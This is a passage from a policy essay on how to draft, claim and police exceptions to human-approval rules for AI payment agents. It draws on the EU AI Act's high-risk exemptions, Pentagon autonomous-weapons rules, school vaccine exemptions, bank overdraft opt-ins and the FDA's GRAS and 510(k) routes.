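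A system that profiles people is always high-risk, regardless of which of the four grounds for an exception it meets. A tool that ranks job applicants by evaluating their personal characteristics is therefore high-risk, even if its provider calls it "preparatory" and a recruiter reads the ranking before deciding.

Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a provider has to demonstrate that a ground for exemption applies, and can't exempt a system simply by adding a requirement for human involvement. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, by contrast, a human reviewer can take a decision out of the rule, because the rule covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. The Commission would also assess connected systems as a whole. Otherwise a provider could split a hiring tool into separate modules that extract facts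 from applications, score them and sort the scores, and claim that each performs a narrow task. The same applies to AI agents that work together. A preparatory function stays exempt if it is genuinely separable and its output doesn't materially influence the decision.

The Commission appears to treat the four grounds as exhaustive, with no general exemption for harmless systems, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026). A provider that meets one of the grounds doesn't have to show separately that its system poses little risk. A harmless system that fits none of the grounds therefore stays in the high-risk category, even though a more dangerous one that fits a ground is exempt. This seems a reasonable tradeoff for avoiding a new debate about risk in every case, provided the grounds are clear, but the terms "narrow" and "preparatory" are not very clear.

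The guidelines are still a draft and will not be binding. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026) reports that consultation closed on 23 July 2026 and that the Commission plans to adopt a final version by the end of the year.

Providers apply these grounds to themselves. Article 6(4) requires them to document their assessment before they sell the system, give the documentation to the authorities on request and register the system. Registration is especially important because, as Kaminski and Selbst point out, the Act gives individuals no right of redress. A rejected job applicant can't use the Act to challenge the provider's classification and may not even know it exists. In November 2025 the Commission proposed dropping registration for exempt systems. The final Omnibus changed the requirement instead of abolishing it, judging by the summary in Digital Policy Alert's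 *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* (2026).

The Omnibus also narrowed the high-risk category, which can include AI that is a safety component of a product such as a lift or a medical device. The European Parliament and Council tightened the definition of "safety component" to exclude systems meant solely for purposes such as user assistance, convenience or better performance, and the provider determines the purpose. This has much the same effect as a fifth exception, but the provider doesn't have to claim it because it is part of the definition.

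### Autonomous weapons and the search for loopholes

The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 covers weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Under the version of January 2023, senior officials must review such a weapon before formal development and again before the armed forces field it. The exempt classes are:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected;
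- weapons that an operator supervises and that defend staffed bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks by striking objects, such as incoming missiles;
- similar supervised weapons that defend deployed drones and other uncrewed vehicles;
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against objects.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need", but not the legal review. Most of the exempt classes depend on facts about the weapon and its target, many of which an engineer could check. The waiver depends instead on the department's own judgment of whether its need is urgent. Keeping the legal review limits the damage if the department grants waivers too freely.

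Alex Turner, a former research scientist at Google DeepMind, drafted rules on a similar subject, expecting people to look for ways around them. In early 2026 the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to accept "all lawful use" of their models. In *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), Turner describes writing a 25-page proposal with contract language that Google could offer instead. The proposal reached DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, and then senior policy staff, but Google signed a deal without restrictions on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance.

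Turner's *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts* sets out two restrictions. A company's AI could not be part of a weapon that selects and attacks targets without appropriate human control, and governments could not use it to profile people who are not already specific subjects of investigation. Turner assumed that Google's cloud business would push deals through any loophole, and much of the text seems designed to close particular ones:

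| Possible way around the rule | Wording that closes it |
|---|---|
| An agency buys data about people and denies "collecting" it | Any route by which the data reach the system counts, including purchase |
| An agency describes a pre-emptive strike as "defensive" | The exception covers only defence against munitions, weapons or uncrewed vehicles already in flight towards what the system protects |
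| An agency describes military operations as "research" | Research is exempt only if there is no live use against real targets |
| A person approves targets too quickly to assess them | Human control is absent if speed or volume prevents real evaluation |
| The AI's own output becomes the reason for investigating someone | A person must establish the grounds from independent sources |

No company has adopted the framework, so it shows what loopholes one insider expected, not whether anyone has used them. Google's actual contract gives his suspicions some support. It used the phrase "should not be used for". Transformer's *Google's Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers* quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI as saying that this phrase, unlike "shall not", imposes no enforceable obligation. Google also agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request,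 according to a report cited in Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026).

Turner's draft also has weak points. Someone must still judge in each case what counts as "appropriate human control." Another exception permits analysis that helps soldiers tell combatants from other people, provided they use it to spare noncombatants and not to find more targets. That condition would be very hard to enforce, because an analysis that identifies who is not a combatant also identifies who might be.

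### Tests for each entry

**Can an outsider check it?** An inspector who distrusts the company should be able to tell whether the exception applied, preferably from records that the company can't easily alter. A bank statement shows whether a payment was under $1,000 and whether the company had paid that account before, but no comparable record shows whether a task was "narrow". Sometimes the law can require companies to collect the evidence. Under the Omnibus, for example, the safeguards for a system intended to generate intimate images should include a way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person depicted.

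The companies that benefit from exceptions will also have to judge whether most of them apply, at least at first, because nobody else can review 10,000 invoices a month. That is tolerable for a dollar limit, which leaves little room for self-serving interpretation, but much riskier for a vaguely worded exception. The law should also bar a company from relying on the agent's own judgment that an exception applies. Otherwise, a fraudster could exploit an exception for urgent payments by sending an invoice that convinces the agent the payment is urgent.

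An exception can specify a purpose, such as "payments needed to protect a patient", or a fact, such as "payments by a hospital to a registered medical supplier". The fact is easier to check, but it would also cover office chairs if the supplier sells them. A purpose is better at excluding such cases, but people can usually describe what they want to do in terms of an approved purpose. Requiring both often works. The hospital must then show that the supplier was on the register and record which patient or ward needed the delivery. An inspector can reject most bad claims on the fact alone and examine the purpose only when the fact doesn't settle the claim.

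**Does the exception overlap another?** A child's kidnapping could fit all three facial recognition exceptions, since the child is a victim, the child's life is in danger and the kidnapper is a suspect. Police can then rely on whichever exception is easiest to justify. The overlap does little harm if the same safeguards apply to all three, as they mostly do in Article 5.

Two exceptions that are harmless separately can be harmful together. Suppose one lets the agent update a supplier's bank details when the supplier confirms them by email, and another exempts payments to accounts already on file. A fraudster with access to the supplier's email can use the first to put a new account on file and the second to get paid from it. Testing each exception separately would miss this, so somebody should try to plan a fraud using the whole list.

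**What overrides it?** Profiling overrides every ground in Article 6(3), and an invoice law needs a similar override. It might require approval, even when an exception applies, if the account details changed in the last 30 days or the bank has issued a fraud warning. The override should also depend on facts that somebody can check, because wording such as "unless the payment appears suspicious" would leave the company to judge for itself again.

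The table applies most of these tests to a few real and invented entries.

| Entry | Can an outsider check it? | Who judges it first? | Purpose or fact? | What overrides it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police search for a trafficking victim | Partly, from the application for authorisation | A court or independent authority, except in urgent cases | Purpose | Nothing, though safeguards apply to every use |
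| Narrow procedural task | With difficulty | The provider | A description that needs judgment | Profiling |
| Urgent military need | Hardly at all | The Defense Department | Purpose | The duty to carry out a legal review |
| Payment under $1,000 to a familiar account | Yes, from bank records | The company | Fact | Recently changed details or a fraud warning |

The payment exception does best on these tests, partly because bank records make payments an unusually easy subject. Police searches and weapons have no such records. An exception that fails a test may still belong on the list, but it needs a stronger safeguard elsewhere, such as prior authorisation for the police.

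### Whether to add a catch-all clause

A drafter who takes Hart seriously will be tempted to end the list with a catch-all such as "and any other payment that poses no significant risk". The argument for one is strong in cases like the hospital's, where nobody would want to punish the person who got the insulin. A catch-all also at least makes officials give a reason. Without one, they may stretch the listed exceptions to reach a sensible result or quietly ignore the violation, as the nursing-home inspector in Chicago did.

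Companies would use a general exception for safe payments to cover ordinary payments too. They would have no reason to prove that an account is familiar if they could just argue that the payment was safe. The other exceptions would become little more than examples, and the law would turn into a flexible standard. "All lawful use" is the extreme version, because it permits everything that some other law doesn't already forbid.

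Even moderate use of a catch-all exception could make the strict default cost more than the flexible standard. In the earlier cost comparison, this would happen if the catch-all wrongly exempted 11 more hazardous deployments.

In a footnote, Holton also wonders whether writing down the unwritten "unless" that judges may attach to every rule would make the rule feel less binding, just as people keep resolutions less firmly when they dwell on their freedom to change them. He offers no evidence, but suggests that Canada's Charter of Rights, which openly allows "reasonable limits" on the rights it guarantees, could be a test case.

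For payment agents, the case against a general catch-all seems stronger. Most needs are predictable, and a company with an unusual need can usually wait for a person to approve the payment. A narrow emergency clause would cover most other cases. It could apply only when delay threatens someone's life or health and no authorised person can be reached. It could also require the company to report the payment the next working day. The hospital could still buy its insulin, and a company that reported an emergency every week would soon attract attention.

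## Deciding how an exception is claimed and who grants it

The steps for claiming an exception affect how many companies use it, and which ones, even if the wording of the exception stays the same. A hospital that uses the emergency clause pays its supplier first and tells the regulator the next working day. The law could instead require the hospital to apply for permission and wait for an answer. That would be useless in an emergency, but it might suit a company that wants its agent to pay new accounts without approval.

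### Making a default harder to leave

Ayres calls the steps for leaving a default its altering rule. If lawmakers don't mind whether people keep the default, leaving it should normally be easy. But lawmakers sometimes have good reason to make it harder.

Lawmakers may make a default harder to leave in order to prevent mistakes. For example, a law can require a particular phrase that the other party is likely to notice, or make people attend a class or pass a test before they opt out. Lawmakers may also add an obstacle when leaving the default harms outsiders but a few people gain so much from it that a complete ban would be wasteful. A moderate obstacle then deters the people who would gain little. Ayres calls the result a sticky default and places it between an ordinary default and a mandatory rule.

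His example has 100 pairs of contracting parties who would all like to replace a default term. Replacing it is worth $5 to each of 80 pairs and $100 to each of the other 20. Each replacement also harms outsiders by either $20 or $25.

| Cost of opting out | Who opts out | Net gain if each opt-out does $20 of harm | Net gain if it does $25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | All 100 pairs | $400 | −$100 |
| $5.01 | The 20 pairs with most to gain | $1,499.80 | $1,399.80 |
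| $100.01 | Nobody | $0 | $0 |

The middle option wastes about $100 of the parties' effort, but it stops 80 opt-outs that each do at least $20 of harm for a gain of $5. A tax on opting out would sort people equally well without the waste, because the government would keep the money. Ayres replies that not every lawmaker can impose a tax.

The example assumes that every opt-out does the same harm, which is unlikely with AI agents. Suppose claiming an exception costs $5,000 a year in paperwork and each avoided approval saves $2. A company with 100 exempt payments a month would save only $2,400 a year, so it wouldn't claim the exception, but one with 7,000 would save $168,000 and would claim it. The paperwork therefore deters the small company but not the one with 70 times as many unchecked payments. As in the earlier sorting example, an obstacle is more useful if it burdens a risky company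 more than a safe one.

Ayres also suggests "altering penalties", which can leave people who opt out of a default by a method the law disfavours worse off than if they had kept it. For example, an invoice law could bar a company from using an exception for a year if it used the exception without filing the required form, even if its payments would have qualified.

### Five ways to claim an exception

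The procedures available to a drafter can be roughly ranked. A "claim" here means a company's assertion that it qualifies to use an exception, and a single claim may then cover thousands of payments.

| Procedure | What the company does | What happens if the regulator does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Self-judgment without a record | Decides that the exception applies and uses it | The company carries on, and nobody else knows |
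| Self-declaration with a filed record | Files a form with its evidence and uses the exception at once | The company carries on, but an inspector can find the claim later |
| Notice and waiting period | Files the form and waits, say, 30 days | The company can start on day 31 |
| Prior approval by an official | Applies and waits for a decision | The company can't use the exception |
| Approval by an independent body | Applies to a court or a panel with no stake in the result | The company can't use the exception |

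The last column matters most when a regulator is short of staff. If the regulator can't review the claims it receives, a notice procedure lets every system through, and prior approval blocks them all, including the safe ones. Replacing self-judgment with a filed record takes much less effort than either procedure and gives inspectors a list to work from.

A law can use different procedures for different exceptions. The AI Act lets providers declare for themselves that a system meets one of the four grounds for exemption from the high-risk category, but police who want to use live facial recognition normally need approval from a court or independent authority. O'Keefe would go further and require an act of Congress for sensitive government uses.

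### School vaccination exemptions

American states require children to have certain vaccinations before they start school, and most have allowed exemptions for religious or personal beliefs. The procedures for claiming an exemption have ranged from a parent's signature to a compulsory class, and health departments have counted the exemptions for decades.

*Nonmedical exemptions to school immunization requirements* (2006), by Omer and colleagues, grouped states by how hard they made it to get an exemption. In states with easy procedures, the exemption rate rose from 1.26% in 1991 to 2.51% in 2004. States with medium or difficult procedures had no statistically significant change. After adjustment for demographic differences, whooping cough was 53% more common where exemptions were easy to get (plausible range 10% to 114%).

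The comparison can't show how much of this the procedure caused, because states where many parents distrust vaccines may also elect legislators who make exemptions easy. A change within a single state is more informative, and Michigan changed its procedure in January 2015.

Before the rule changed, Michigan parents could get a vaccination waiver at school. Michigan Public (2021) reports that some did so because their child had fallen behind on vaccinations and a waiver was convenient. The new rule required parents to attend an education session at the local health department first. Nina Masters, who led a University of Michigan study of the change, told Medical Xpress (2021) that it caused only a short-term decline. Exemption rates fell by 32% and then rose by 26% by 2018, which would leave them about 14% below where they started. Having to go to the health department probably deterred parents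 who had only wanted to save time, but did little to stop those who objected to vaccines.

Parents also learned which claims brought the fewest questions. *Methods of Current Practice* reports that some of the staff who ran Michigan's sessions said in interviews that more parents were giving religious reasons because staff could not question them further. If one exception on a list requires less explanation than the others, companies will probably learn to claim it too.

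A procedure also depends on the people who run it. Michigan's health officials introduced the session by administrative rule while Republicans controlled the legislature and the governor's office, according to Michigan Public (2026). The state rule is still in force, but one county health department has since replaced the session with a handout, so parents there have to do much less to claim an exemption. The department's medical director complained that the state's requirements discourage parents from using exemptions the law gives them, Bridge Michigan reports.

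California went further and abolished belief exemptions from the 2016–17 school year. Medical exemptions tripled in the first year, from 0.17% to 0.51% of kindergartners, according to KTVU's *Study*, a news report on research by Paul Delamater and others. Some of that increase may have been legitimate, because the same law let doctors consider factors such as family medical history (Los Angeles Times, *After California got rid of personal exemptions for vaccines*, 2017). But *Medical exemptions to mandatory vaccinations* cites a study in which medical exemptions grew most in the counties where belief exemptions had been most common.

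Medical and belief exemptions together fell from about 2.5% to just over 1%. But when Delamater, Pingali and colleagues (2019) counted every route by which a child without all the required vaccinations could enter kindergarten, they found that medical exemptions and exemptions for homeschooling and independent study had largely replaced the lost belief exemptions. Much of the real improvement came from a fall in conditional admissions, which let children start school before they have had all their doses.

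California required a doctor to approve each medical vaccine exemption, but parents could choose the doctor. Local health officials told researchers they were frustrated at having no authority to approve or refuse exemptions, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Medical vaccine exemptions increase after elimination of nonmedical exemptions*. In San Diego's main school district, one doctor wrote nearly a third of all medical exemptions, according to Axios' *California kindergarteners have low rate of vaccine-exemptions* (2023). Some doctors gave reasons such as "eczema" and "food allergies", the Los Angeles Times (2019) reported. An AI law that let companies choose and pay the auditor who certifies their exceptions could have the same problem.

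The legislature responded with state review. Under a law in force since 2020, state medical staff look for schools where fewer than 95% of pupils have their vaccinations and for doctors who write five or more exemptions a year, according to CSBA's *Immunization requirements for California students*. Since 2021, doctors have also had to issue new exemptions through a state database and follow national medical criteria. The California Department of Public Health's *Kindergarten Immunization Assessment, 2024-2025* reports that medical exemptions have fallen to 0.1% since the database opened.

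| Kindergarten children in California | 2015–16 | 2016–17 | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief exemption | 2.37% | 0.56% | 0.0% |
| Medical exemption | 0.17% | 0.51% | 0.1% |
| Unvaccinated or partly vaccinated, in a category that needs no exemption | Not yet a category | 0.5% | 3.1% |

The last row covers homeschooled children, those in independent study without classroom teaching, and those who receive special education services. Their parents don't have to claim an exemption. The group is now larger than the belief exemptions were before California abolished them. In El Dorado County, where 38% of pupils attend virtual schools, 96% of children in classroom-based schools have all their vaccinations, compared with 40% in virtual ones.

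Parents did not necessarily move from one way of avoiding the vaccination requirement to the next. Independent study expanded during the pandemic for other reasons, and the department doesn't know how many children are enrolled in it. *Evaluation of Trends in Homeschooling Rates After Elimination of Nonmedical Exemptions* found no associated increase in homeschooling up to 2020. *School Vaccine Coverage and Medical Exemption Uptake* found that medical exemptions did not rise in New York after the state abolished belief exemptions in 2019. A regulator that tightens one exception should still count the cases that avoid the rule by other routes, especially routes that require no claim.

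### How banks talked customers out of a protection

Vaccination rules involve two parties, parents and health officials. An AI oversight law would also involve vendors, who may have their own reasons to want customers to claim exceptions. A US rule on bank overdrafts shows how much influence a company with such an interest can have.

Before 2010, many banks let customers overdraw their accounts with a debit card and charged them for it. A typical $27 fee on a $20 purchase, repaid after a week, amounted to annual interest of more than 7,000%. Willis (2013), in *When Nudges Fail*, reports that 14% of customers paid over 90% of all overdraft fees. A new rule then stopped banks from charging for overdrafts at cash machines or on one-off card purchases unless the customer had agreed to the service. Regulators expected most people to keep this default, as employees tend to stay in a pension plan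 when their employer enrols them.

Banks set about changing their customers' minds. By November 2010, one large bank had persuaded:

- 53% of customers who had been overdrawing ten or more times a year;
- 41% of those who had overdrawn four to nine times;
- 21% of those who had overdrawn less often.

So the people the rule was mainly meant to protect were the most likely to give up its protection. By 2012, more than half of new customers at some large banks were agreeing to do so.

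The rule already had several safeguards. Customers had to take a deliberate step to agree, banks had to give them a separate notice and a confirmation, and those who refused were entitled to the same account terms. But banks could make agreeing as easy as pressing a button on a cash machine. They telephoned frequent overdrafters and stationed staff beside the machines. Some customers had to answer the question before they could reach their online accounts, so keeping the default took as many clicks as leaving it.

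In one survey, almost half of those who agreed to the overdraft service did so partly to stop the marketing. Sixty percent wanted to avoid a fee for declined card payments, but no such fee existed. In another survey, more than half of those who had paid one of these overdraft fees didn't believe they had ever agreed to the service.

Willis concludes that a protective default is likely to fail when a company opposes it and has access to customers who find the options confusing or have no firm preference. These conditions could easily hold when vendors sell AI agents. Human approval makes an agent slower and more expensive to use, so a vendor can sell the agent more easily if customers believe human approval is unnecessary. The vendor also designs the setup screen, and customers seldom know how often the agent will make mistakes on their invoices.

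Most companies are harder to fool than a person who is short of money, and Willis expects marketing to have little effect on customers who understand their options. But a company may want an exception without being persuaded, because other people bear some of the harm from an unchecked payment, whereas a bank's customer pays the whole overdraft fee. The vendor could complete the declaration in advance and leave the company to click "submit".

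Willis discusses the drawbacks of obstacles such as fees, delays or compulsory advice. They cost money to run, and they can deter people who ought to leave the default and hurt those who leave it by mistake. Companies also find ways around them. If customers had to agree before every overdraft, banks might add a consent box to every cash withdrawal, and people would soon tick it without thinking.

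Two other remedies look more promising for AI. One is a waiting period. Borrowers with some expensive US mortgages must keep a default arrangement for paying taxes and insurance for a year before they can opt out. A company could likewise be required to run its agent with human approval for three months before claiming an exception. The wait would show how many of the agent's payments the company's reviewers had rejected.

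The law could also reduce what the vendor gains from exceptions. When US rules limited the fees credit card companies could charge customers for exceeding their credit limit, some companies dropped the fees because the returns no longer justified the effort. An AI law could make the vendor share the losses when a customer relies on an exception the vendor recommended.

### When a claim is worth checking

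Checking every claim thoroughly would reduce the problem of misleading declarations, but a regulator can't always afford it. Halac and Yared (2020) model this trade-off mathematically in *Commitment versus Flexibility with Costly Verification*. A "principal" sets limits for an "agent" (a person or firm, not a piece of software) that knows more about the situation but always wants to go further than the principal would like. The principal can check the agent's information, at a cost.

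If checking takes few enough resources, the best arrangement is a "threshold with an escape clause". The agent can do what it likes up to the threshold. If the threshold constrains it badly enough, it can ask for a check, and the principal then allows whatever the facts justify.

In an invoice law, the threshold might be a $1,000 ceiling for exempt payments to familiar accounts. A company that thinks $5,000 would be safe could apply for a higher ceiling, and the regulator would examine its records and set the ceiling the evidence supported.

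Some invented figures show which applications deserve a check. Suppose one costs the regulator $4,000 and lasts a year, and every needless approval costs the company $2. If the higher ceiling would spare the company 2,000 needless approvals a month, it saves $48,000 a year, so the check is well worth paying for. With 100 a month, it saves only $2,400. The two costs are equal at about 167 approvals a month. If the regulator needed outside specialists and a check cost $60,000, that figure would rise to 2,500. (Any harmful payments that the higher ceiling let through would raise it further.)

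Halac and Yared find that when checks are expensive, the principal may do better to check only intermediate requests and let some larger ones through unchecked. One explanation is that a very large allowance may be unattractive to anyone who doesn't need it, so somebody with a moderate need would rather accept a check than take far too much.

Copying this into an AI law would be a mistake, because few companies would ever consider a payment ceiling too high, and the most careless would ask for the largest. The result also depends on the principal being able to stick to a decision that turns out to be inefficient. If it can't, Halac and Yared find that the threshold with an escape clause is always the best arrangement. Most regulators probably can't, since an official who has just confirmed that an agent is safe will find it hard to refuse the exception.

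A regulator whose checks are expensive would do better to keep the escape clause but limit who can use it. For instance, it could charge applicants for the check, so that only companies with a lot to gain would apply. If a check would cost more than any company could save, the law should have a threshold and no escape clause. A check is also worth less if it is unreliable, and even a long test of an AI agent can miss a failure that appears only after the regulator has granted the exception.

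### Matching the procedure to the exception

Microsoft's design guidelines, which Ayres discusses, advise programmers not to ask users to confirm an action they can easily undo. Someone who deletes a file by mistake can get it back from the recycle bin, so a warning every time would waste more effort than it saved. An oversight mandate can likewise make exceptions quick to claim where mistakes can be easily undone, and require a slower procedure where they are permanent.

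| Harm if the exception is wrong | Number of claims | Regulator's capacity | Suitable procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small and easy to undo | Many | Low | Self-declaration with a filed record, plus checks on a random sample |
| Serious, but the company can undo it if somebody notices early | Moderate | Enough staff to read every notice | Notice and waiting period |
| Permanent | Few | Trained staff who can test the evidence | Prior approval by an official |
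| Permanent, and the official's own agency wants the exception | Few | Any, because more staff wouldn't remove the conflict of interest | Approval by an independent body |
| Permanent | Many | Low | No individual claims: exempt only cases that records can identify, or keep the default |

The table omits self-judgment without a record because keeping a record takes almost no extra work when software already logs each payment. The fourth row would cover agencies that grant themselves waivers, as US agencies can under the government's rules for its own AI. A separate clause covers emergencies.

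Legislators are most likely to get the last row wrong, since prior approval sounds safe. Suppose 1,200 companies apply in a year and each application takes ten hours to assess. Three officials who each spend 1,500 hours a year on this work can decide 450 applications. That leaves 750 waiting at the end of the year, and a company that applies then will wait 20 months for an answer. If the law instead used a 30-day notice period, the same officials would read 450 notices and let the other 750 companies proceed unexamined. Both procedures need more staff or fewer claims to work.

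### Signs of delay and favouritism

A regulator can hide delays, even from itself, by reporting only the average time for completed decisions. That average can stay low while difficult applications sit untouched for a year. The age of the oldest pending applications and the number of applications companies withdraw are more revealing. If the law sets a deadline, officials may reset it by asking for more information just before it expires, so the regulator should also publish how often they do that.

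If applications take eight months and emergency claims suddenly double, some companies are probably claiming emergencies for ordinary payments because they are tired of waiting. Others may start to argue that their systems fall outside the law. Faster decisions, rather than heavier fines, may be the remedy in both cases.

Favouritism in granting exceptions is hard to detect because each approval can look reasonable on its own. The regulator should publish its decisions with reasons, so that a rejected applicant can compare its case with the successful ones. The regulator can also compare approval rates for large and small companies, and for applicants with and without a former official as an adviser.

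A large number of exceptions linked to one person or company is another useful warning, as it was with the San Diego doctor. An AI regulator could copy California by automatically reviewing any official, auditor or vendor connected with an unusual number of exceptions. The number alone proves little, since a specialist in immune disorders would properly sign many vaccine exemptions, and the vendor with the safest agent ought to have many exempt customers. A fairer test is to remove the names from a sample of approved applications and ask a second official to decide them again. If that official would refuse a third of one colleague's approvals but hardly any of the others', the regulator has good reason to investigate.

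## How exceptions have grown in other fields of regulation

Over the years, officials may add entries to a list of exceptions, read the old ones more broadly or stop checking whether claimed exceptions apply, until the default governs few of the cases its drafters had in mind. People who fear this exception creep usually cite a few famous failures, but it is harder to establish whether it is a general tendency. Most of the evidence comes from the United States.

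### Counting exceptions in American law

Researchers at the Mercatus Center at George Mason University measure American regulation by counting terms that impose obligations, such as "shall", "must" and "may not". This is more careful than counting pages, as critics of regulation often do. They found that these terms have increased by nearly 20% since 1997. *Unrules*, by Coglianese and colleagues, borrows this method and also counts words that lift obligations. From nineteen candidates, they chose five: "waive", "exclude", "except", "exempt" and "variance", along with related forms such as "waiver".

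To check the lists, two people with legal training read 150 words drawn at random from federal regulations, half from each list, with 500 words of context on either side. They found that 95% of the words did what the lists assumed. But they agreed that the meaning was clear in only 115 of the 150 cases, so even lawyers can find it hard to tell what an exception does.

| Source | Words that lift obligations | Words that impose them | Ratio |
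|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Register, the government's daily journal (2016) | 146,894 | 746,742 | 1 to 5.1 |
| Code of Federal Regulations, the regulations in force (2017) | 241,225 | 1,429,897 | 1 to 5.9 |
| United States Code, the statutes in force (2019) | 80,566 | 524,647 | 1 to 6.5 |

The trend depends on the source. In the Federal Register, words that lift obligations have become more common relative to words that impose them, reaching one for every 3.5 in some years. In the Code of Federal Regulations, however, the ratio hardly changed between 2005 and 2017, as the number of words that lift obligations grew by about 20% and the number that impose them by 23%.

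The Code is the better guide to the law in force, because the Register also prints proposals, explanations and notices. The Register's ratio can rise just because agencies write more about exemptions. But the Code data cover only thirteen years and leave out the waivers that agencies grant to individual applicants. The researchers looked for those waivers in the Register and found an average of 567 notices a year labelled as waivers or exemptions between 1979 and 2016, about one for every six final rules. The true number must be higher, since few agencies have to publish their waivers there.

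Word counts don't measure how much an exception matters. In 2015 the agency that insures private pensions used a few words to exempt about 94% of pension plans and their sponsors from many of its reporting requirements. A clause that lets an official waive a whole set of engine standards for any manufacturer counts as one word, whether the official uses it once or a thousand times. An exception can also grow to cover most of a field while its wording stays the same, which is roughly what happened with food ingredients.

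### Food ingredients that companies declare safe

Since 1958, American manufacturers have needed approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before they use a new food additive. The requirement doesn't apply to a substance that qualified experts generally recognise as safe (GRAS). According to *Whose Burden Is It Anyway?*, the legislators who debated this exception talked about salt, pepper, sugar and vinegar.

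The exception for ingredients "generally recognized as safe" (GRAS) is part of the statutory definition of "food additive", which *Out of balance* (Matouskova, Neltner and Maffini, 2023) quotes. A company that considers its ingredient GRAS can therefore conclude, without applying for an exemption, that the ingredient isn't an additive and that the approval requirement doesn't cover it. The statute itself provides for this reclassification.

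The FDA has changed its procedure several times:

| Period | What the company does | What the FDA does |
|---|---|---|
| 1960s | Often asks for an opinion letter, hoping for a place on a published list | Answers the letters and keeps the list |
| From the early 1970s | May file a petition | Publishes the petition, invites comments, and affirms or denies that the substance is GRAS |
| From 1997 | May send a notice | Reviews the notice internally and says whether it has questions |
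| Proposed in 2026 | Must send a notice, but need not wait for an answer | Reviews the notice while the company sells the product |

The second procedure followed a scare over cyclamate, a sweetener on the FDA's list. Research in the late 1960s showed that cyclamate caused cancer in rodents, and President Nixon ordered a review of every GRAS substance. The 2013 article *Secret Ingredients* reports that the FDA eventually reviewed 422 of the substances on the original list. In 1997 the agency stopped affirming substances as GRAS, citing limited staff and resources. If it is satisfied with a notice now, it sends a "no questions" letter, which states that the FDA has not made its own determination of whether the substance is GRAS.

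By 2011 companies and their trade bodies were making most of the decisions. A chart in *Erratum* (2013), a correction to that article, puts the number of GRAS substances at 4,646. The FDA had judged 944 of them safe, an expert panel run by the flavour industry's trade association had judged another 2,702 safe, and manufacturers had judged an estimated 1,000 safe on their own. The exception covered almost as many substances as the law's ordinary category, food additives, which contained 5,292.

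The legal test did not get easier in the meantime. FDA's *Generally Recognized as Safe (GRAS)* explains that a company relying on scientific studies needs the same quantity and quality of evidence as it would for approval of an additive. The exception grew through changes in who applied the test and whether anyone else saw the result, so someone checking only the wording would have missed the growth.

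The FDA's proposed rule, *Substances Generally Recognized as Safe* (2026), would reverse part of this by making the notices compulsory. The agency published it in August and is taking comments until 9 December. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reports that the FDA complains of inadequate safety analyses and of products that stay on the market after it stops evaluating a notice. A company can ask the FDA to stop, so it can withdraw a notice that is going badly and keep selling the product. The FDA has received more than 1,200 notices, according to Henderson's *FDA Proposes Mandatory GRAS Notifications for Ingredients Introduced to U.S. Food Supply* (2026), but it doesn't know how many substances have gone unreported.

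Of the claims procedures compared earlier, the FDA would move from self-judgment without a record to self-declaration with a filed record. This is an improvement because inspectors can't examine an ingredient they don't know about. But the sanction is weak, since a company that doesn't notify the FDA risks being given higher priority for later review, according to Gibson Dunn's *FDA Proposes Mandatory GRAS Notification for Food Substances* (2026), which also lists seven exceptions to the new duty.

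The FDA loosened its GRAS procedure because it was short of staff, then gave much the same reason for not tightening it. It used to argue that compulsory notices would need too many resources, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *No More GRAS Self-Affirmations?*. In 2016 it said it lacked express authority to require them, according to Arnall Golden Gregory's *Self-GRAS No More?*. An AI oversight mandate could avoid the second difficulty by giving the regulator express power from the start to require a filed record for every exception, even if the regulator doesn't use that power at first.

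### Medical devices and the growth of precedent

Makers of new medical devices must in principle put them through a full review of safety and effectiveness. A device can avoid this review through the 510(k) route, named after a section of the statute, if it is "substantially equivalent" to one that the FDA has already allowed. Only 1% of devices went through the full review, according to a 2011 report by the Institute of Medicine that Coglianese and colleagues cite. David Kessler, a former head of the FDA, has described 510(k) as "a little loophole" that became the rule.

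The 1% figure exaggerates the problem somewhat, because the other 99% include many simple products that nobody would want to put through a full review. Between 2005 and 2009, 70% of recalls of high-risk devices involved products that had come through 510(k), but this is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all high-risk devices used that route. The route would look dangerous if the share was 40%, but safer than the alternative if it was 90%. Neither the 1% figure nor the 70% figure shows a change over time.

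The 510(k) process does suggest how an exception can grow, however. Later applicants can cite each device that the FDA clears, so every use of the exception widens the range of possible comparisons, even if officials apply the same test with the same care.

Suppose an AI law exempted any payment agent that was "substantially equivalent" to one already exempt, and officials counted an error rate up to 10% higher as equivalent. If the first exempt agent makes 20 harmful payments in 10,000, the second could make 22 and the third about 24. After ten steps, an exempt agent could make 52. Each decision would look reasonable, and each applicant could fairly say that the regulator had accepted a similar difference before. Comparing every applicant with a fixed benchmark, such as the first agent's error rate, would prevent this.

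Medical AI already raises this difficulty, since a program that reads scans can also reach the market by comparison with an older program. Two programs may have similar overall accuracy on the same task but make mistakes on different patients, so "equivalent" needs a more careful definition for these programs than for bandages.

Aircraft makers can use a comparable route. Regulators certified Boeing's first 737 MAX model as an amendment to an existing design, and two of these aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019. Coglianese and colleagues cite official estimates that certification typically takes three to five years for an amendment and five to nine for a new type of aircraft. The amendment route avoids the waste of certifying every part of an aircraft again because the manufacturer has changed the seats. It also gives companies a reason to call a product a new version of an old one whenever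 they plausibly can, since doing so saves several years. AI developers release new versions every few months, so they would have many chances to use a similar exception.

### Exemptions for what already exists

New laws often exempt existing products and businesses, partly to win their owners' support or at least reduce their objections. The US Clean Air Act of 1970 applied certain pollution limits only to plants that were new or significantly modified. The exemption was meant to matter less each year as old plants closed, but it made those plants more valuable, so owners kept them running longer when they might have built cleaner ones.

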